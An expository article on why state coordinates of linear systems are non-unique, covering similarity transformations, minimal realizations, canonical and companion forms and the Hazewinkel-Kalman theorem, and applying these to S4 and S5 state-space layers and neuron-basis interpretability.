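# Non-unique state coordinates and canonical forms in linear systems and deep state-space layers

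## State, realization and change of coordinates

A linear system models a process that turns an input signal into an output signal. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Such models describe electrical filters and vibrating structures, at least approximately. Engineers of the 1930s mostly described these systems by their inputs and outputs. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) traces how the needs of aerospace and process control around 1960 turned attention to a second description, which adds a list of internal variables called the state. Since about 2021, neural networks have also used this state description. Layers such as S4, S4D, S5 and Mamba have at their core a linear system whose matrices the network learns from data, and they compete with the transformer's attention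 mechanism in processing long sequences such as text and audio.

An engineer can measure a system's input and output, but the state is a choice of description, and infinitely many choices give exactly the same output for every input. By convention, control theory textbooks pick one of these descriptions, called a canonical form, usually because it makes some calculation easy. Someone who studies a trained network wants to know instead whether a single state variable, say the seventh of sixteen in one channel of a layer, has a meaning of its own or owes its values to an arbitrary choice of axes.

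### The system and its kernel

In continuous time the system consists of two equations:

x'(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The input u and the output y are single numbers at each moment. The state x is a column of n numbers, and x' is its rate of change. A is an n-by-n matrix, B a column and C a row, all constant over time. Many texts add a term Du to the output, but this term doesn't depend on the state, so a change of state coordinates leaves it unchanged. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, described the state as the least information about the past needed to predict its effect on the future. The model for this idea is Newtonian mechanics, where the present positions and momenta of particles, together with future forces, determine all later motion.

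Suppose the system is at rest, with x = 0, and receives a unit impulse, a very short and sharp push, at time zero. The push sets the state to B. After that there is no input, so the state follows x' = Ax, and the solution is x(t) = exp(tA) B, where the exponential of a matrix M is the power series I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + and so on. The output is therefore

K(t) = C exp(tA) B

and this function is the kernel, or impulse response. It fixes the response to every other input as well. Any input is a succession of thin impulses, and by linearity their effects add up: the output at time t is the integral of K(t - s) u(s) over all earlier times s. The words "from rest" matter, because a state that starts at some other value x(0) adds a term C exp(tA) x(0) that does not depend on the input.

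Engineers often work with the Laplace transform of the kernel, the transfer function H(s) = C (sI - A)⁻¹ B. It contains the same information as the kernel, written as a ratio of two polynomials in s. For a stable system, H(iω) gives the size and delay of the response to a steady oscillation of frequency ω.

A system with two state variables is enough to show almost everything that follows. Take

A = diag(-1, -2), B = (1, 1), C = (1, 1)

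with B standing upright as a column. The first variable decays by itself at rate 1 and the second at rate 2. The input pushes both equally, and the output is their sum. The kernel is K(t) = exp(-t) + exp(-2t), and the transfer function is 1/(s + 1) + 1/(s + 2), which equals (2s + 3)/(s² + 3s + 2).

### Changing coordinates

Let T be any invertible n-by-n matrix, and describe the same system by z = Tx in place of x. Each new variable is then a weighted sum of the old ones. Three lines give the new equations and the new kernel:

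z' = Tx' = TAx + TBu = (TAT⁻¹) z + (TB) u

y = Cx = (CT⁻¹) z

CT⁻¹ exp(t TAT⁻¹) TB = CT⁻¹ · T exp(tA) T⁻¹ · TB = C exp(tA) B = K(t)

The third line holds because neighbouring factors T⁻¹T cancel in every power of TAT⁻¹, leaving T at the left end of the series and T⁻¹ at the right. Replacing (A, B, C) with (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) is a similarity transformation, and any triple that produces a given kernel is a realization of it. *State-Space Realizations* (2008), a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, applies the same argument to the transfer function and concludes that every transfer function has infinitely many realizations, because there are infinitely many invertible matrices.

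Textbooks sometimes make one choice of state coordinates look inevitable. A common choice is the output and its successive derivatives, and *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026) raises the question of why one should use it. This choice is not required, since any state related to it by an invertible matrix works equally well. The same text points out that the characteristic polynomial of A stays the same under such a change, so the eigenvalues and any conclusion about stability do too.

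In the two-variable example, take an arbitrary matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 1), so that z₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂. The new triple is

TAT⁻¹ = [1, -3; 2, -4], TB = (4, 3), CT⁻¹ = (-1, 2)

where the semicolon ends a row. After a unit impulse at time zero the two descriptions run as follows.

| Time | x₁, x₂ | z₁, z₂ | Output as x₁ + x₂ | Output as -z₁ + 2z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, 1.000 | 4.000, 3.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
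| 1 | 0.368, 0.135 | 1.239, 0.871 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.135, 0.018 | 0.424, 0.289 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

The outputs also agree for other inputs. Under a constant input of 1, for example, x settles at (1, 0.5) and z at (3.5, 2.5), and the output is 1.5 in both coordinate systems.

The entries of the second triple are misleading when read one at a time. The top left entry of the new matrix is +1, which suggests a variable that amplifies itself, although the system only decays. The output weight of z₁ is negative, although both terms of the kernel are positive. Whether a variable is inactive also depends on the coordinates. When x = (0, 1), the first variable is zero, but z = (1, 1), so both new variables are active. A claim that a coordinate is inactive under some condition therefore holds for only one set of axes.

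### Minimality and Kalman's theorem

Similar realizations have the same kernel. The converse needs a condition, because a realization can include state variables that don't affect the kernel. For instance, we can add a third variable to the example, with x₃' = -5x₃ + u and weight zero in the output, without changing the kernel. Replacing -5 with -7 doesn't change the kernel either, but no change of coordinates connects the two versions, since similar matrices have the same eigenvalues.

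Two properties rule this out. A realization is controllable if some input can steer the state from any point to any other. It is observable if the input and a record of the output are enough to determine the initial state. The third variable above makes the realization unobservable because it never shows in the output. A variable that did show in the output but that no input could change would make the realization uncontrollable. Kalman defined both properties in terms of coordinates. A system is controllable if no choice of coordinates splits the state variables into two groups such that neither the input nor the first group affects the second. It is observable if no choice of coordinates produces a group of variables that affects neither the output nor the remaining variables.

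A constant system with n states is controllable exactly when its controllability matrix, with columns B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B, has full rank n. It is observable exactly when its observability matrix, with rows C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹, has rank n. In the running example, the controllability matrix is [1, -1; 1, -2] and the observability matrix is [1, 1; -1, -2]. Both have determinant -1, so the system is controllable and observable.

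A realization is minimal if no other realization of the same kernel has fewer state variables. Minimal realizations are exactly those that are both controllable and observable, a theorem that De Schutter credits to Kalman. Kalman also showed that every kernel of a constant, finite-dimensional linear system has minimal realizations with constant matrices, and that a single constant invertible matrix T turns any one of these into any other. If the matrices vary with time, T may vary too, and *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) works out this case for neural layers. An experimenter who feeds signals into a system at rest and records the output can learn only its controllable and observable part, up to a choice of state coordinates.

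The matrix T in this theorem is unique, and De Schutter gives a formula for it. With one input and z = Tx, T is the new controllability matrix times the inverse of the old one. For the example, this is [4, -5; 3, -4] times [2, -1; 1, -1], which equals [3, 1; 2, 1], the matrix chosen above. Uniqueness also makes it possible to count how much of a realization is arbitrary. A realization with n state variables, one input and one output has n² + 2n entries. The choice of T accounts for n² degrees of freedom, and the kernel fixes only the remaining 2n. At n = 16, a realization has 288 entries, but 32 numbers are enough to describe everything an outside observer could detect.

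### When physics picks the axes

Kalman distinguished the state from a system's inputs and outputs: "The state vector x must always be regarded as an abstract quantity." Inputs and outputs have concrete physical meaning, so one cannot freely replace them with combinations of one another. The theory gives the state no such physical meaning, so the axes used to write it as a list of numbers are an arbitrary choice.

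Engineers are right to speak of state variables as voltages or velocities, but they know what the variables represent from looking at the device. If the running example were built from two capacitors that discharge at different speeds, x₁ and x₂ would be the charges on those capacitors, up to units, while 3x₁ + x₂ would not be the charge on any component. Kalman remarked that one could equally well wire up an analog computer according to any other realization. A computer wired to the matrix [1, -3; 2, -4] would respond to every input as the capacitors do, but its voltages would be z₁ and z₂.

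In Kalman's own circuit example, the separation between state variables and input-output behavior is complete. The circuit has two parallel branches, one with an inductor and one with a capacitor, and its component values are balanced so that it behaves like a plain resistor at its terminals. The state variables are both physical quantities, the magnetic flux in the inductor and the charge on the capacitor. The applied voltage drives their sum, which does not affect the current, while the current depends on their difference, which the voltage cannot change. The kernel, which describes the response from rest, therefore contains no information about either variable or about which axes are natural.

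In practice, physical knowledge constrains the entries of the matrices. For a mass on a spring with position and velocity as the state, the first row of A has to be (0, 1), because the rate of change of position is velocity. If the sensor reads position, C has to be (1, 0). Together, these constraints leave only one possible T. System identification, the field that estimates models from measured signals, treats finding this T as a separate task. *Identification of parameterized gray-box state-space systems* (2014) notes that estimating a general model is now easy, but that the estimate is unique only up to similarity, so the physical parameters of the true system may no longer be in an extractable form. Recovering them means searching for the T that restores a known physical structure. *Blind Identification of State-Space Models in Physical Coordinates* (2021) does this for mechanical systems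 by first identifying a model in a canonical form and then solving a set of equations for the transformation to blocks of positions and velocities.

A trained neural network has no physical components, such as capacitors, to define its state variables, and no law requires one state variable to be the derivative of another. Any preferred axes must come from the architecture or the training.

### Inside a state-space layer

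The layer for which this question is simplest is S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. Its core is the pair of equations above, with one number coming in and one going out. Since the layer works on sequences, it replaces continuous time with steps of length Δ:

x_k = Ā x_(k-1) + B̄ u_k, y_k = C x_k

A standard formula gives the matrices Ā and B̄ in terms of A, B and Δ. The kernel becomes the sequence of numbers CB̄, CĀB̄, CĀ²B̄ and so on, and the output is the convolution of this sequence with the input. Applying the change of coordinates T before or after discretization gives the same result.

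A neural network carries hundreds of features or more at each position of a sequence, but one such system handles only a single feature. S4 therefore runs H independent copies in parallel, one per feature, or channel, each with its own state. A linear map then mixes the H outputs at each position separately. Nonlinear functions between the layers prevent the stack from being equivalent to one large linear system.

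For the freedom of coordinates everything depends on where the nonlinearity acts. Bonassi, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models*, put the layer in the language of control engineering:

x_(k+1) = A x_k + B u_k

η_k = C x_k + D u_k

y_k = σ(η_k) + F u_k

A Wiener model is a linear system followed by a fixed nonlinear function of its output, and a deep state-space network is a chain of these models. The nonlinear function σ acts only on the linear system's output η, so the state x carries over to the next time step without passing through σ. The rest of the network depends on x only through the combination Cx.

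By the three-line derivation, changing the coordinates in one channel of one layer leaves η the same at every step. So σ(η), the mixture of channels and the input to the next layer are also unchanged, and the network computes the same function. Each channel can have its own T. A network of six layers, with 256 channels per layer and sixteen state variables per channel, would therefore have 6 × 256 × 16², or 393,216, freely adjustable numbers in its T matrices.

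Gu and colleagues state in Lemma 3.1 that (A, B, C) and (V⁻¹AV, V⁻¹B, CV) compute the same operator from input to output. They write x = Vx̃, so their V is the inverse of T. S4 starts training from the HiPPO matrix, whose state stores a compressed record of the input's history, but computing with that matrix directly is slow. By the lemma, they can switch to coordinates in which A is a diagonal matrix plus a simple correction, and the network trains in those coordinates. The state coordinates of a trained S4 layer therefore depend partly on a choice made for speed. A general T would turn A into a full matrix, which makes the layer slower to run without changing what it computes.

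*Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) also proves the lemma, in discrete time, under the name P-equivalence. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, where they describe an "inherent redundancy" in the state description and use it to reduce the number of parameters. Their own layer, COFFEE, lacks most of the freedom that S4 has. COFFEE multiplies each state variable by a learned weight and passes the product through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The result controls how strongly that same variable changes at the next step. If one mixed the variables, the sigmoids would act on the mixtures and the layer would compute something else. Rescaling a variable is still harmless, because the learned weight can absorb the factor, and Zattra and colleagues use this remaining freedom to set every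 entry of B to 1.

The lemma applies only to the function that a trained network computes. Gradient descent, the usual training method, takes different steps in different coordinates, so training could still favour some axes over others even where the architecture does not.

### Privileged bases

The same algebra appears in interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks compute what they do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses when it makes sense to study the individual coordinates of a network's internal activity. It gives word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words, as a case where it does not. If a random invertible matrix M is applied to all embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights applied to them, the model behaves identically but every coordinate is different. This is the same argument as for z = Tx,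 with M in place of T. In other parts of a network, the architecture makes the coordinate directions special, typically through a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of directions a privileged basis and reserve "neuron" for its members.

A privileged basis does not guarantee that single coordinates mean anything. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons and spread each concept over several neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They regard a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Without one, any apparent meaning of a single coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers then have to find interesting directions by other means, such as taking the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman".

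Experiments on image networks support the link between nonlinearity and meaningful axes. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) measured how well single neurons match predefined visual concepts, then rotated the axes at random and measured again. Rotation worsened the match in an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, but not in modified networks without the activation function at that point, though these had far fewer concept-matching units in any basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) built activation functions that single out unusual axes. After training, the activity clustered around those axes and not around the standard ones, which is good evidence that the activation function itself causes the alignment. For purely linear stretches of a network, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023)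 gives the textbook case, in which the output of the first of two linear layers is rotated and the second layer undoes the rotation, so the two layers together still compute the same function.

Researchers disagree about how much single neurons reveal in large language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a transformer's feedforward blocks are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to find better directions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one large model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once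 in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. By contrast, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the loss increase at 2.9% across 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

All four studies concern neurons in the strict sense, meaning units to which a nonlinear function is applied individually. An S4 network also has such units, where σ acts on each channel's output. Its state variables come before the output matrix C, and σ does not act on them individually. Like word embedding coordinates, they can therefore be expressed in a different basis without changing the architecture's input-output behaviour, provided the surrounding matrices are changed to match.

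## What makes a form canonical

Control engineers resolve the freedom of state coordinates by agreeing on a rule that selects one realization for each kernel. Two people who follow the rule write the same system with the same numbers, so they can compare models entry by entry. It is less clear whether those numbers describe any property of the system that does not depend on the rule.

### Classes, invariants and representatives

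Two realizations are equivalent if a similarity transformation turns one into the other, and a realization's equivalence class is the set of all realizations equivalent to it. By Kalman's theorem, the minimal realizations of each kernel form exactly one class.

An invariant is a function of the matrices that has the same value throughout a class. The sum of the diagonal entries of A is an invariant, and equals -3 for both diag(-1, -2) and [1, -3; 2, -4]. The top left entry is not, since it is -1 in the first matrix and 1 in the second. Guidorzi (1989), in *Equivalence, Invariance and Dynamical System Canonical Modelling*, calls an invariant complete if different classes always have different values. The eigenvalues of A are invariant but not complete, because changing C from (1, 1) to (1, 2) in the running example changes the kernel but not the eigenvalues.

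The standard example of a complete set is the sequence of Markov parameters, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. A change of coordinates leaves them unchanged for the same reason as the kernel. They are the kernel's samples in discrete time and, as De Schutter notes, its value and successive derivatives at time zero in continuous time. For the running example they are 2, -3, 5, -9, 17 and so on, whichever triple one uses. For example, CB is 1·1 + 1·1 in the original coordinates and -1·4 + 2·3 in the others.

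Finitely many Markov parameters are enough. Every matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, here A² + 3A + 2I = 0, so each Markov parameter equals -3 times the one before it minus 2 times the one before that. The first four, 2, -3, 5 and -9, give two equations that determine the coefficients 3 and 2, and every later parameter can then be calculated. For a minimal system with n states, one input and one output, the first 2n Markov parameters are a complete set, which agrees with the earlier count of 2n numbers that an outside observer can detect. With several inputs and outputs, each Markov parameter is a matrix, and many of its entries are redundant. *Input-output invariants for linear multivariable systems* gives a selection of entries that is complete without redundancy.

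A set of canonical forms, in Guidorzi's definition, is a set of realizations that contains exactly one member of each class. One rule that produces such a set for controllable systems with a single input is to choose the axes in which the controllability matrix becomes the identity. The transformation T then has to be the inverse of the old controllability matrix, so there is no choice left. For the running example the result is

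A = [0, -2; 1, -3], B = (1, 0), C = (2, -3)

which is one of the companion forms. The entries that vary from system to system are the two coefficients of the characteristic equation, with their signs reversed, and the first two Markov parameters. All of them are invariants. Guidorzi shows that this is no accident, since the members of any set of canonical forms correspond one to one with the values of any complete set of independent invariants.

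Many forms that textbooks call canonical fix only the shape of the matrices. For instance, the original triple and A = diag(-2, -1), B = (5, 1), C = (0.2, 1) both have a diagonal A, and they have the same kernel. Even with A diagonal, one can still reorder the variables and multiply each by any nonzero factor. With sixteen distinct real eigenvalues, that leaves about 21 trillion possible orders and sixteen free factors, compared with 256 free entries in a general T. A true canonical form needs further rules, such as sorting the eigenvalues and setting every entry of B to 1.

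### Unique but arbitrary

A rule can determine a unique set of axes that has nothing to do with how the system works. For example, exactly one realization in each class of minimal two-state systems satisfies the rule "choose the axes in which the controllability matrix is [4, -5; 3, -4]". This rule therefore defines a canonical form, just as the rule with the identity matrix does. In the running example, it gives z₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂, the coordinates chosen arbitrarily earlier. Any other invertible matrix would also define a canonical form.

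The identity matrix is at least simpler, and simple rules tend to give matrices that are easy to compute with, though this is a convenience for the person doing the calculation.

### Five tests for interpretation

A form whose coordinates are to be interpreted one at a time should have five properties, which can serve as tests.

Uniqueness means that the form leaves little freedom in the choice of state coordinates. Reordering the state variables does less harm than mixing them, because reordering changes only their labels, while mixing two variables leaves neither intact.

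A canonical form is stable if a small change in the system changes the coordinates only slightly. Without stability, a finding about the seventh coordinate, for example, may no longer hold after a few more training steps. Continuity is necessary for stability but not sufficient, because a continuous form can still magnify a tiny change a thousandfold.

Decoupling means that each coordinate evolves separately. In the running example, x₁ decays at its own rate whatever x₂ does, but z₁' = z₁ - 3z₂ + 4u, so predicting z₁ requires knowing z₂.

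Relevance means that the size of a coordinate reflects its effect on the output. If we measure x₁ in units a thousand times smaller, its values become a thousand times larger and its weight in C a thousand times smaller. A researcher who ranked the variables by typical size would then put x₁ far ahead of x₂, although the system had not changed.

Extension means that the form survives the step from one input and one output to several.

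These five tests apply only to the coordinate system. Even if a form passes all of them, its coordinates may not correspond to anything a person would recognize, and only experiments on a particular model can show whether they do.

### Canonical forms and identifiability

Engineers who estimate models from measured data encountered the problems of stability and extension early. In *Parametrizations of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Glover and Willems (1974) asked how to write A, B and C in terms of unknown parameters so that estimation has a unique solution and no system of interest is left out. They call a parametrization locally identifiable if no other nearby parameter values give the same transfer function, and globally identifiable if no other values at all do.

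A diagonal form with two states shows the difference between local and global identifiability. Suppose B is fixed at (1, 1) and the unknowns are the two eigenvalues and the two entries of C. Swapping the two state variables gives a second, distant set of values with the same transfer function, so the parametrization is locally but not globally identifiable. An algorithm may reach either set, depending on its starting point. If B is also free, rescaling the state variables gives other values arbitrarily close by with the same transfer function, so the parametrization is not even locally identifiable.

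For minimal systems, Glover and Willems test local identifiability by treating the entries of T as additional unknowns and checking whether the derivatives of the triple (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) with respect to all the unknowns are linearly independent at T = I. In the two-state diagonal case with B fixed, the four parameters and four entries of T give eight unknowns, the same as the number of entries in the triple. Freeing B gives ten unknowns for eight entries, so at least two directions must be redundant, and these are the two rescalings.

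Denham, writing in the same journal issue as Glover and Willems, argued for canonical forms. He pointed out that systems with nearly the same response can have very different state descriptions, so estimates of the matrices may not converge as more data are collected unless a convention makes the description unique.

Glover and Willems's objection concerns systems with several inputs, where the controllability matrix has more columns than the n states and a canonical form needs a rule for choosing n columns as axes. The usual rule goes through the columns from left to right, keeps each one that is linearly independent of those before it, and counts how many of the kept columns belong to each input. These counts are invariants because a change of coordinates can neither create nor remove a linear dependence. Guidorzi does the same with outputs, and in his worked example with five states and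 two outputs, the counts are 3 and 2.

The counts are whole numbers and cannot change gradually, so the form splits into separate families of matrices, one for each list of counts. One family covers almost every system. The others have fewer parameters and cover the systems on the first family's boundary. To conclude from noisy data that a system lies on the boundary, one would have to estimate a determinant as exactly zero. As a system approaches the boundary, some entries of A grow without limit, and entries of C shrink to compensate. Glover and Willems therefore advised against using true canonical forms in identification.

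They did accept that some such convention is necessary when an engineer knows little about a system except perhaps its number of states. A trained network is an extreme case because no physical knowledge determines its state coordinates.

### The theorem of Hazewinkel and Kalman

In the mid-1970s, Hazewinkel and Kalman used algebraic geometry in *On Invariants, Canonical Forms and Moduli for Linear, Constant, Finite Dimensional, Dynamical Systems* to show that no canonical form can vary continuously over all controllable systems with two or more inputs.

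A continuous canonical form is a rule that turns every realization in some set into an equivalent one, gives two realizations the same result exactly when they are equivalent, and produces a result whose entries vary continuously with those of the original. No such rule exists on the set of all realizations. If C = 0 and B ≠ 0, then multiplying B by any nonzero number t gives an equivalent realization, so the rule must give the same result for every such t. By continuity, it must also give that result at t = 0, where the realization is not equivalent to the others. The question of whether a rule exists becomes interesting once such cases are excluded by requiring controllability or minimality.

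Hazewinkel and Kalman proved that controllable systems have a continuous form given by algebraic formulas if there is one input, and none if there are two or more. They left the minimal case open, and noted that minimal systems with a single output do have such a form, whatever the number of inputs. Hazewinkel (1975), in *On the Nonexistence of Continuous Canonical Forms for Linear Dynamical Systems*, stated the answer for real minimal systems, no longer restricted to algebraic formulas, and proved it for some combinations of dimensions. The full proof followed in Hazewinkel (1977), *Moduli and Canonical Forms for Linear Dynamical Systems II*:

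Real minimal systems with n states, m inputs and p outputs have a continuous canonical form if and only if m = 1 or p = 1.

The theorem still holds when A is restricted to real, distinct and nonzero eigenvalues, so it covers even systems that are easy to diagonalize. If B and C must also have full rank, a continuous form exists in two more cases, n = m and n = p. With as many inputs as states, for example, B is an invertible square matrix, and T = B⁻¹ turns it into the identity.

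The positive half of the theorem is easy to prove. With one input, the controllability matrix is square and invertible, and its inverse serves as T and varies continuously with A and B. With one output, the observability matrix is square and invertible, and it serves as T and varies continuously with A and C.

For the negative half, Hazewinkel constructs a closed loop of systems along which any continuous rule contradicts itself. One state, two inputs and two outputs are enough to see how. Let A = -1, let B be the row (cos θ, sin θ), and let C be the column with the same two entries. The kernel is exp(-t) times the matrix

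CB = [cos²θ, cos θ sin θ; cos θ sin θ, sin²θ]

With a single state, T is a nonzero number τ, which multiplies B and divides C. As θ increases from 0 to 180 degrees, B goes from (1, 0) to (-1, 0) and C also changes sign, so the kernel returns to where it began. A canonical form would multiply B by a factor τ(θ) that is never zero. If the form is continuous, so is τ, and τ keeps the same sign throughout. But the first and last systems have the same kernel, so the form must give them the same B, which requires τ(180°) = -τ(0°).

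At each point of the loop, the possible scales τ of the state form a line, and together these lines form a Möbius band. Any continuous curve that goes once around the band must cross its centre line, where τ = 0. For larger n, Hazewinkel builds a similar loop, with the determinant of T in place of τ. With only one output, C would be a single number that had to change sign along the loop, so it would pass through zero, where the system would not be observable. Wherever C is nonzero, one could set it to 1.

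### A form that jumps

An example with A = -1 as before, both entries of C equal to 1, and B = (ε, 1) illustrates the theorem. The first input has only a weak effect. One canonical form scales the state so that the first nonzero entry of B is 1. Another scales B to length 1 and makes its first nonzero entry positive. The table gives the state just after a unit impulse at the second input. Both outputs are 1 in every case.

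| ε | State if first nonzero entry of B is 1 | State if B has length 1 and its first nonzero entry is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| -0.01 | -100 | -1.000 |

The three systems are so similar that an experimenter would struggle to tell them apart. Under the first rule, the state goes from 100 to 1 to -100, with the tiny output weights that Glover and Willems warned about. The second rule keeps the numbers moderate but still flips the sign of the state. By the theorem, no refinement can remove every such jump across all minimal systems of this size.

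In terms of the five tests, no form can combine complete uniqueness, stability and extension. One has to accept some residual freedom, such as an undetermined sign, tolerate jumps, or give up using one rule for all systems. A form with jumps can still be useful. Hazewinkel (1980), in *(Fine) Moduli (Spaces) for Linear Systems*, notes that mathematicians use the Jordan form of a matrix all the time even though it is discontinuous, but adds that a form meant to remove superfluous parameters in identification "had better be continuous".

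### Overlapping local coordinates

In the example just given, setting the second entry of B to 1 works well near ε = 0. It fails only for systems in which that entry is zero, and for those we can set the first entry to 1 instead. For every controllable system with one state and two inputs, at least one of these two rules works. Where both work, multiplying the state by a known factor converts one form to the other.

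The general construction picks n columns from B, AB, A²B and so on, where AᵏB_j may be chosen only if B_j, AB_j, …, Aᵏ⁻¹B_j are chosen too. Hazewinkel calls this a nice selection. In the region of systems where the chosen columns are linearly independent, using them as the basis for the state gives a continuous canonical form. Every controllable system lies in at least one such region. For two states and two inputs, Hazewinkel and Kalman work out the three possible selections: both columns of B, the first column and A times it, or the second column and A times it. The regions fit together into a smooth space in which each point is one equivalence class, so nearby systems have nearby descriptions as long as one can switch canonical forms between regions.

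Glover and Willems also recommended this for estimation. A system may then have several descriptions, but only one for any given selection of columns, and one chooses a selection whose determinant is safely away from zero. The number of selections grows quickly, and a system with 16 states and 16 inputs has 300,540,195. Working near one particular system doesn't require listing them all, but the coordinates depend on the selection, and nothing in the theory makes one good selection more meaningful than another.

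### S4 and S5

Each channel of an S4 layer has one input and one output, so it falls under the favourable case of the theorem, in which a single continuous form covers all minimal systems. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) point out in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* that one can also view the whole layer as a single system with H inputs and H outputs. That system is block-diagonal, with one block per channel, so a form applied to each block separately remains continuous.

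S5, which Smith and colleagues introduced in the same paper, replaces the separate systems with one system that has H inputs, H outputs and P state variables. This system mixes the features itself, so S5 doesn't need the linear mixing step that follows the separate systems in S4. The negative half of the theorem applies to S5 when there are two or more features. Storing the eigenvalues as complex numbers does not change this, because the layer treats them as conjugate pairs and so represents a real system. Using complex coordinates throughout would not avoid the problem in general either, because Hazewinkel and Kalman's result for controllable systems and algebraic formulas also holds for complex matrices.

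S5 keeps A diagonal, which removes most of the freedom and leaves each state variable with its own row of B and column of C. Each variable is then a one-state system with many inputs and outputs, like the earlier example with the jump. In an S4 channel with diagonal A, each variable has a single nonzero entry in B, and setting this entry to 1 fixes the variable's scale and sign. In S5, one can scale the row of B to length 1, which fixes the variable's scale, but no continuous rule fixes the sign, or the phase if the eigenvalue is complex, for all possible layers.

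Whether an S5 state variable "goes up" when a certain word appears therefore depends on the sign convention. This is a small problem within one model, and for two checkpoints from the same training run, one can choose the signs that bring the rows of B closest together. Independently trained S5 layers may have no such natural match.

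## Companion forms

For a system with one input, a companion form fixes the state coordinates completely, including the sign and scale of each state variable. Its matrices contain only zeros, ones and the coefficients of the transfer function, so anyone who knows the transfer function can write them down directly.

### From coefficients to matrices

Write the transfer function of a system with n states as

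H(s) = (b_(n-1) sⁿ⁻¹ + ... + b₁s + b₀) / (sⁿ + a_(n-1) sⁿ⁻¹ + ... + a₁s + a₀)

The construction has two steps. The denominator turns the input u into an auxiliary signal v, whose nth derivative is u - a₀v - a₁v' - ... - a_(n-1)v⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. The numerator then gives the output, y = b₀v + b₁v' + ... + b_(n-1)v⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. The state variables are v and its first n - 1 derivatives. Each is the derivative of the one before it, which puts ones just above the diagonal of A, and the equation for v fills the last row. This is the controllable companion form. In the running example, (2s + 3)/(s² + 3s + 2), the equation is v'' + 3v' + 2v = u with y = 3v + 2v', so

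A = [0, 1; -2, -3], B = (0, 1), C = (3, 2)

The University of Illinois notes show the same structure as a chain of integrators. The input enters at one end, each integrator feeds the next, and a weighted sum of all the variables returns to the start. In the original variables, v is x₁ - x₂ and v' is -x₁ + 2x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are the charges on two capacitors, the first companion coordinate is the difference between them.

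In discrete time, delays replace the integrators. The state holds the last n values of v, and at each step every value moves one place along the chain. The new value of v is the current input u minus a sum of the stored values, weighted by the a coefficients. If these coefficients are all zero, v equals u and the state is a list of the last n inputs.

The observable companion form follows by transposition. A single number equals its own transpose, so C exp(tA) B = Bᵀ exp(tAᵀ) Cᵀ, and one can transpose A and exchange B with C without changing the kernel. For the example this gives

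A = [0, -2; 1, -3], B = (3, 2), C = (0, 1)

Here the second coordinate is the output and the first is y' + 3y - 2u. The form obtained earlier by making the controllability matrix the identity has the same A, but B = (1, 0) and C = (2, -3). In discrete time its coordinates are the last n inputs that would have brought the system from rest to its present state. Bryutkin, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification*, count eight canonical forms for systems with one input and one output.

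### Proof of uniqueness

Suppose T takes a controllable system (A, B, C) with one input to the controllable companion form (A_c, B_c, C_c). The entries of A_c are coefficients of the characteristic polynomial, which no change of coordinates alters, and B_c is (0, ..., 0, 1) by definition. From TAT⁻¹ = A_c and TB = B_c it follows that

T AᵏB = A_cᵏB_c for every k

For k = 0 to n - 1, these equations say that T times the old controllability matrix equals the new one. Since the old matrix is invertible, this is De Schutter's formula for T (the new matrix times the inverse of the old one), and C_c = CT⁻¹ follows. This T always works, because A and A_c satisfy the same characteristic equation and the equality therefore extends to k = n. For the example,

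T = [0, 1; 1, -3] · [2, -1; 1, -1] = [1, -1; -1, 2]

whose rows are the two combinations x₁ - x₂ and -x₁ + 2x₂ found above.

Bryutkin and colleagues use this uniqueness to estimate systems from noisy data. When they treat every matrix entry as unknown, the probability distribution over the entries has many separate peaks. The distribution over companion coefficients is much easier to sample. They state their prior assumptions about the eigenvalues, which they consider more interpretable than matrix entries, and then convert these to coefficients.

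### The Vandermonde matrix

That conversion has a simple structure. Let A be diagonal with distinct poles λ₁, ..., λₙ, and let every entry of B be 1. The first companion coordinate is some weighted sum of the original ones, t₁x₁ + ... + tₙxₙ. Each later coordinate is the derivative of the one before, and differentiation multiplies the ith term by λᵢ (the input cancels until the end of the chain). Therefore

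T = V · diag(t₁, ..., tₙ)

where the first row of V is all ones, the second row is λ₁, ..., λₙ, the third is their squares, and so on up to the power n - 1. This is a Vandermonde matrix. The weight tᵢ is 1/p'(λᵢ), where p is the characteristic polynomial and p'(λᵢ) equals the product of the differences between λᵢ and all the other poles. In the example, V = [1, 1; -1, -2] and the weights are 1 and -1. For the companion form whose controllability matrix is the identity, T is exactly the inverse of Vᵀ.

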